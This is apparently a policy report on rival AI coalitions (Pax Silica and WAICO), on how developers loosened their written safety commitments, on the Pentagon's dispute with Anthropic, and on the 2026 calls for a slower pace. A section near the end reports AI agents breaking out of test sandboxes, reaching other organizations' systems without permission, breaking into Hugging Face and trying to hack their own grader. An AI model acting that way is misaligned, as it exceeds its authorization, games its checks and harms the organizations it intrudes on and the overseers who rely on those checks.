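A council of all the members will make decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership, so if all 38 signatories ratified, 26 could meet and 18 votes could carry a decision. If only three had ratified, two would be enough for a quorum. Magliveras thinks the organization could later issue legally binding principles without negotiating another treaty, which the UN bodies on AI cannot do. For now, a member's main legal obligation is to pay its share of the budget.

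### Who joined and who stayed out

Pax Silica began with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. India followed on 20 February, during the week of the New Delhi summit. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) called this a sign that India and the United States were repairing relations after a difficult year. Ten more members joined at the June summit, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Panama. Tanner and colleagues put the total after the summit at 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

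These members control much of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics fault the group for leaving out Canada and Mexico, America's partners in the USMCA. Canada did attend the launch as a guest.

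WAICO's 29 original signatories met in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. António Guterres attended, and the signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

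SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Malaysia. No major Western democracy has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea, Nigeria or Egypt. India and the United Arab Emirates belong with China to the BRICS group of large emerging economies but signed up to Pax Silica instead. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, relays a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's land and people, though their share of the population is closer to about 40%.

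Kazakhstan joined both coalitions within a month. It has minerals that the United States wants and a long border with China, so it gains from working with both countries. Its choice suggests that governments can look to each coalition for different benefits, even if the founders see them as rivals.

Few WAICO members other than China have much of an AI industry, but together they have many votes. Each national body in ISO has one vote, so members that agreed on a position beforehand could influence which technical standards pass. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's functions. Standard-setting may be China's most practical way to influence the rules, because standards committees attract little attention and their decisions often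 end up in contracts.

### What the United States offers

The American AI exports programme is older than Pax Silica. On 23 July 2025, the day his AI plan came out, Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications. Kratsios announced further details in New Delhi in February 2026. As Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, describe them, the new parts are:

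- a "national champions" initiative that would build partner countries' leading AI companies into the American packages
- financing through lenders such as the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank
- a technology corps within the Peace Corps, whose members would help governments use AI in public services.

The first part responds to the complaint that Washington treats allies only as customers. Scott and Pan doubt it goes far enough. They argue that countries offered an entirely American package will worry about becoming dependent, and that packages combining American and allied technology would sell better.

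The money for Pax Silica itself is less certain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal agencies, could not establish from public records how much of this the government had set aside or spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Tanner and colleagues say the money was repurposed from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking.

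The first large project is the Silicon Highway, a cargo-tracking system that would begin in Panama. Companies would attach a digital record of origin to shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals. Customs officers would clear verified shipments faster, which could give them more time to inspect suspicious cargo. The State Department offered up to $50 million for a single award, but its public listing gave the programme's total estimated funding as $0. Applications closed on 20 August, and Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a winner by mid-November.

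### The hold on Fable 5

In mid-2026 the US government put a hold on the release of Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. In the title of a July article that Tanner and colleagues cite, Cameron Kerry of Brookings called the hold an "embargo" that "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

The hold worried partners because American developers control access to their best models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights on servers that they or their cloud suppliers run, so a ministry in another country rents access and can lose it if the company or the US government changes its mind. Scott and Pan reported on 1 June that partners feared a "kill switch" that Washington could use to force them into a diplomatic agreement. Delaying a new model is milder than switching off one already in use, but the hold showed that the government was prepared to decide when a private company's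 product would reach its customers.

At the G7 summit in France that June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Britain and Japan had signed the Pax Silica Declaration six months before, which promised to try to provide access to "trusted partners". The discussion of a new scheme suggests that the declaration had not given them reliable access.

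The hold was temporary, and in November Anthropic released a later version, Fable 5.2, to the public. Allies still have reason for doubt because the government keeps its framework for early access to frontier models, finished in August, private. They cannot tell what might lead it to delay another model.

Holding back a dangerous model can be a sensible precaution, and partners worried about safety might welcome it if they knew what test the model had to pass. Scott and Pan recommend that the United States and its allies write the safety and security standards for exported AI together. Joint standards would give buyers some protection against arbitrary decisions, but the administration would have to accept shared rules, which it has mostly resisted.

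So far the doubts have had little visible effect on governments' choices. Scott and Pan wrote that as of early 2026 partners turning to local suppliers was still "more a risk than a reality". Ten governments, including that of the United States, signed another Pax Silica text in November, after the hold.

### What China offers

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, at the Shanghai conference where Li proposed WAICO. Its 13 points cover shared infrastructure, open-source software, technical standards and safety testing, and they treat the UN as the main place for governments to work on AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) quotes the plan's aim of helping developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Before the UN dialogue in Geneva, governments ranked that kind of help first, so China was offering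 what many of them had asked for.

The direct aid is modest. China plans about 5,000 training places through centres linked to regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Even if WAICO's members got all of them, each would get only about 130. A development agency also released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas and a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries.

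Chinese models are a bigger attraction. Just before the 2026 conference, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House reports that it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two Anthropic models, and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Alibaba's Qwen models have nearly a billion downloads, though that figure overstates the number of users because companies and automated systems often download the same model repeatedly.

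The Fable 5 hold raised doubts about whether governments could count on continued access to AI models, but a government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing later decides. This independence is incomplete because even a heavily compressed model of Kimi K3's size needs more than a terabyte of memory, so many users in poorer countries will still rent it from a cloud company. China could also stop releasing its newest models, and Beijing would then face the same doubts about access as Washington. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download their weights.

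The United States has also begun to compete on open models. Nvidia has released an open-weight model, Nemotron 3.5, and the joint statement of June 2026 promises cooperation on "both open and closed-source models". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants the US government to lower its barriers to open models so that American ones can compete with China's.

### Do China's own rules bring it influence?

China has had binding national rules on AI since 2022, when it began requiring companies to register recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion. Rules on deepfakes and generative AI followed in 2023, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and ensure the chatbot's answers conform to "core socialist values". The rules therefore protect the state's control of information at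 least as much as they protect people from dangerous models.

These rules have little reach abroad. The 2023 measures exempt services that a company does not offer to the public inside China, so a Kenyan company that downloads Kimi K3 and uses it in Kenya has no duties under them. China also cannot count on its own version of the Brussels effect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China and so have no reason to follow its rules.

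WAICO's members have not simply copied Chinese law either. Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024 that sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's law does, and Vietnam passed a law a year later that also does this. Both countries signed the WAICO agreement, so they evidently see no conflict between using a European idea for their rules and joining a Chinese organization for other reasons.

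Cheap technology is a better explanation for China's appeal. Chatham House argues that without impressive models, Beijing's attempts to lead on governance would "lack traction". China had most of its rules in place by 2023 but founded WAICO only after its models had become competitive, which fits this explanation. But technology cannot be the whole explanation, because Laos, Pakistan and Belarus had close ties with China long before Kimi K3 and would probably have joined an organization that offered much less. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad, which had already built such ties in many member countries.

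China's domestic rules probably help its image. When Xi launched WAICO, he called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to make AI more secure, and China already had some of these. The US had no comparable federal rules in September, when Trump posted that America's guardrail was the Justice Department, as Roytburg reported. China's claim to lead on frontier safety is weaker. Its AI safety association, CnAISDA, mainly represents the country in international discussions, and the Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. CAISI, its US counterpart, has tested dozens, although it lacks legal power.

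The American AI plan claims that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, and China's experience partly supports this. Popular models have helped China build a coalition of governments but have not yet led those governments to adopt Chinese rules. A commentary in the party newspaper Global Times, quoted by Asia Times, described China's influence over AI "norms, rules and standards of access" as still to come.

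### Sceptics and progress since October 2026

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration at a retreat for Pax Silica's founders. The signatories were the original seven plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The declaration aims to strengthen efforts against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). It proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial sites and technology security.

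The main complaint about Pax Silica is that it has no public roadmap. The working groups are an example. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said in January that the coalition would create such groups as it grew, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. Ten months later, the groups were still a proposal. Bureaucracy Times points out that the new declaration leaves open how members will carry out their commitments. A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, though this request is not yet law. Bean lists complaints from other critics, who call the coalition unfocused and too centred on the United States.

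Bean still considers Pax Silica the best-placed group of its kind. Its purpose is also clearer if it is judged as industrial policy rather than diplomacy. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, sees Pax Silica as a sign that Washington now cares less about slowing its competitors than about staying ahead at the frontier and finding markets to pay for the next advance. On that view, a coalition with chipmakers, minerals and rich Gulf investors makes sense without common rules, which would also explain why its founding declaration contains so little on safety.

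Many sceptics think WAICO is mostly for show. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a set of comments from a Central European think tank, describes China's bid for leadership as "more aspirational than impactful" and notes that little is known about WAICO's funding and specific projects. It also warns against dismissing the bid and suggests that people may misjudge WAICO by treating it mainly as a norm-setting body when much of its purpose is development aid.

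China's foreign ministry has since announced, in November, that the national legislature had ratified the agreement. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) relays the ministry's briefing, in which the spokesman said that there were 38 founding members and that China was taking the lead in ratifying. The treaty therefore probably still had fewer than the three ratifications it needs.

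Two weeks later, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten governments of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The charge of exclusion is partly fair, since Pax Silica admits only partners that Washington trusts, while WAICO is open to any state the council approves. But this openness will bring WAICO's members little benefit until they agree on a budget and how to spend it.

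## How developers' written safety commitments changed under competition

Outside the EU, China and a few American states, limits on dangerous AI models are mostly promises developers wrote for themselves. Between October 2024 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened at least one of these promises. Google linked its change to competition between countries, while OpenAI and Anthropic cited other developers and did not name China. In the month of Anthropic's largest revision, the US government began punishing the company for refusing to drop two limits.

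### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. They came from the United States, China and the Middle East, among other places, according to NCC Group's *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024). The Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

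Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The text makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalize one that breaks its commitments.

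Some of the same companies had been slow to keep an earlier promise. At Bletchley in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Trump returned to office nine months later, so the dominance policy cannot explain the delay.

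The Seoul promise to publish frameworks went better. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, counts 12 companies with a framework, including Anthropic. But having a framework did not determine how a company would behave when it was in a hurry. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published any report on the model's safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

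### What changed, and which rivals the companies named

| Change | Earlier wording | Later wording | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Would loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency" | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Any frontier developer |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight and due diligence, in line with international law and human rights | No company or country, but a contest that "democracies should lead" |
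| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium" risk | Might adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "Another frontier AI developer" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Guard models against theft by most insiders | Sophisticated insiders no longer covered | Nobody |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | Firm promise to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are also careful | Other AI developers |

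#### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google wrote its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it replaced the list with promises of human oversight and due diligence, which do not rule out any particular product.

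Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the change in a blog post two weeks after Trump's inauguration. They described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They did not name China, but they were the only executives to justify one of these revisions as part of a contest between political systems.

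Google also had a commercial reason to drop its pledge. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began offering Claude to them through Palantir. These changes all came while Biden was president. The pledge limited what Google could sell in a market its American competitors had already entered, so Google might well have dropped it even without the argument about democracies.

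#### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to release a model with "High" capability if safeguards sufficiently minimize the danger. The change is smaller than it seems because the old framework already took safeguards into account when scoring a model's risk.

The clause on competitors matters more. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

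- confirm rigorously that the risks in the wider world have changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions should stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and the third gets easier to meet as competitors become less careful, because a second dangerous model adds less to the overall risk once one is already on the market. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of the two versions, welcomes the new attention to models that OpenAI uses internally, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the company does not explain how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

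In explaining when it might lower its own safeguards, OpenAI did not say which rival it had in mind. It could have been DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed American companies that January, or Google or xAI. OpenAI also did not mention competition with China, though it had cited that competition a month earlier to argue for lighter regulation.

#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

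Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened an exception to this promise. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if any frontier developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic states the exception in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and adds that it would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic widened the exception three months before Trump took office, so its promises began to weaken before the dominance policy.

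In May 2025 Anthropic was about to need its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time. These protections guard against the theft of a model and its use to make weapons. That month the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves it had to guard against. It justified this on technical grounds, saying that few employees could steal a model and that the change did not significantly affect the risk.

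The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It said it would keep some of its old promises whatever other developers did, including the ASL-3 protections already in place. It turned the more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

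- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory trials that could show whether they really help people make weapons take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end.
- The United States had "an anti-regulatory political climate", in which the government put competitiveness and economic growth first.
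- No company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described its strictest standard of security as "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic put more weight on a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One of its executives told Time, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company's press statement cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected competition to make keeping it too damaging, but it conceded in the policy that the situation it feared, with less careful developers pulling ahead,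 "has not yet arisen".

#### When Anthropic would still delay a model

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 contains two firm promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level is being careful, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

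Anthropic promises the most caution when it is far ahead, which is also when the leader in the racing model is most cautious. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the most dangerous case in the model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors no longer binds it if even one developer near the frontier, in any country, is careless. The company does not name China or any other country as a competitor. Its policy mentions foreign states mainly as possible thieves of models and as governments that should harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

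#### Did Anthropic break its word?

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it went back on its safety commitments, and some conclude that no developer's commitments are worth much. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but came to a more favourable view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, which must cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks.

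They make a reasonable case for honesty but undervalue what the old promise could do. They acknowledge that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that releasing a model despite the promise would have caused a scandal. A company that reports high risk and then defends going ahead will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

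#### How much came from the dominance policy

These revisions look more like a response to commercial rivalry than to a race with China. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and both described the danger as another developer's lower standards. That unnamed developer could still be Chinese, so the wording does not rule out that China played a part.

The dominance policy seems to have affected Anthropic mainly by leaving the collective action problem in place. Anthropic had hoped its own policy would lead governments to require similar precautions from every developer. A federal requirement would have bound its American competitors, though not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Biden's government had not imposed one either, but by 2026 the federal government was trying to override requirements that states had imposed. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's reasoning gives it a strong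 duty to lobby for regulation, and they think it has done less than that duty requires.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2025 under an agreement worth up to $200 million. In a January 2026 memorandum, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into their AI contracts and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Anthropic accepted most military uses but wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

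Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to agree. When it refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The designation bars military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Governments normally use such measures against suppliers that a foreign adversary might control.

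Anthropic published its weaker scaling policy on the day of the meeting, but Hegseth's ultimatum is unlikely to have caused the change. The policy covers how the company tests and protects its models, whereas the dispute was about what a customer may do with them. A rewrite of that length also takes much longer than a few days to prepare.

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. OpenAI said the contract was consistent with similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but it accepted the language on "lawful" uses that Anthropic had rejected. Commercial competition strengthened the government's threat, because the Pentagon could replace Anthropic with another American developer.

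#### Two courts disagree

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

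On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Until a higher court settles the matter, developers cannot be sure that the Constitution protects them when they publicly refuse a military use.

The government has a reasonable argument that elected leaders, not a software supplier, should decide how the military uses a weapon. It could have acted on it by letting the contract end and buying from someone else. The designation went further because it also affected Anthropic's sales to other companies. In June, Trump's security memorandum, NSPM-11, made part of the government's position a general rule for military suppliers.

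The penalty against Anthropic was the most direct government pressure on developers' promises since 2025. Hegseth argued for speed by citing military rivalry, so the race framing contributed, though the Pentagon might have resisted a supplier's veto in any period. Anthropic kept both limits despite the penalty, but other developers saw what they could lose if they refused similar demands.

### Promises that held

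OpenAI slowed its next model, Astra, in August 2026, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had committed the company to halting development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had this ability. The company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised more testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

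Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power a training run needs. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. People outside the company were using it by October.

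OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a written promise can survive competition, since Anthropic and Google were releasing strong models throughout those months. But OpenAI also had another reason for caution. One of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, and the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. After such a public failure, OpenAI might have slowed down even without a framework. The company later said that the pause set it back against competitors, according to a summary of its post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

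The rule that slowed Astra may change. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because models were reaching levels it had only imagined in 2023. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The paper calls for developers to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which would be stricter than the current rule if OpenAI made it a requirement.

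Accounts conflict about the staff behind these promises. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company replied that the team remained. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in researchers from four outside organizations to evaluate its models and monitoring. Outside assessors can check claims the public would otherwise have to take on trust, although OpenAI still chooses whether to let them in.

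Anthropic's record is also mixed. It has kept the ASL-3 protections it introduced in 2025. Since February 2026 it has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But in July it narrowed which employees automatically see an unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

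#### From promises to legal duties

US state laws on frontier developers and the EU's code of practice both drew on developers' voluntary safety frameworks. California can now fine a large developer for failing to follow its published framework. This makes commitments harder to break, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU code. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose. OpenAI keeps its promises that go beyond the law in another document, its Preparedness Framework. A developer can therefore abandon its more ambitious promises without breaking the ones that a regulator enforces. The law has made it harder for developers to abandon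 the basic duties to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they manage them, whatever their competitors do.

### Chinese developers' promises and the scores

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organized by China's government-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about risks. Unlike the companies at Seoul, they did not promise to set thresholds at which they would stop developing a model. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework closer to the American ones, with "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

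The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades developers' safety practices with the help of outside experts. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu received grades around D, but so did Meta and xAI, two of the largest American developers, so an American developer cannot assume that its most careless competitor is Chinese.

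Those grades cover safety practices in general. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies, none of them Chinese, on how well they kept promises made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so a company that protected its models well but kept its methods secret would have scored badly. They also scored each company only once, so the results don't show whether companies kept their promises better before January 2025.

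## The 2026 calls by AI companies for a slower pace

Between July and November 2026, employees of American AI companies and then several of their chief executives asked for help in slowing AI development. President Trump was rejecting new rules at the time, and the companies were still releasing models. The executives wanted limits that would also apply to their competitors. In September they got a voluntary accord on safety checks, which does not limit how fast each company develops AI.

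### Agents that broke out of tests

Developers test AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, in closed environments meant to keep them off other people's computers. Several of these environments failed in 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during an evaluation and then accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their environments.

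The most serious incident was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The agents worked as a group and attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

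The incidents fit the idea that competition makes developers careless, but they do not prove it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. The executives may have been worried about a competitor, or may have thought the warnings were wrong. Basu's summary does not mention China as a reason.

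### The employees' letter and the September calls

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

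Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for the title of the essay he published on 12 September. An Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns a few days earlier, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly controlled group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast goes far beyond what the agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

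The first reason is also the main premise of the dominance doctrine, which holds that whoever first gets AI to do most AI research will pull permanently ahead. Supporters of the doctrine conclude that the United States must hurry, while Amodei concludes that developers could lose control of the process if they do.

He also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he argued, models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from extra time. Current models do show these problems, and he thinks another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three parts:

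- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
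- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately but did not promise to slow down alone. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call by the following Monday. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among the call's supporters. Amodei and Altman repeated their warnings at the UN Security Council later that month.

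#### Why a company might race and ask for a limit

Gan's model of three racing companies shows how an executive can sincerely do both. In the model, another month of delay reduces the danger ahead because safety research has longer to catch up. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. If the companies decided together, they would accept another month for a cut of 0.25 percentage points in the hazard. A company deciding alone would want a cut of about 8.3 points, made up of:

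- 0.25 points for the cost of waiting for its profits
- 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger it creates
- 7.5 points because a head start improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

The 7.5 figure depends on Gan's assumption about how hard the companies race. In the main case, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a company deciding alone wants a cut 33 times as large as the group does. If the chance is 25%, it wants a cut about 7 times as large. In both cases, each company keeps racing until a common rule stops the others too. American CFC producers had similar reasons in 1986 when they backed international limits that would bind their foreign competitors.

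The companies' behaviour that autumn fits this explanation. On 29 September OpenAI launched products that make AI more persistent and independent. The same day Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In a leaked prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This does not show that the executives were insincere, but they had a great deal of money at stake in how any limit was written.

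### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

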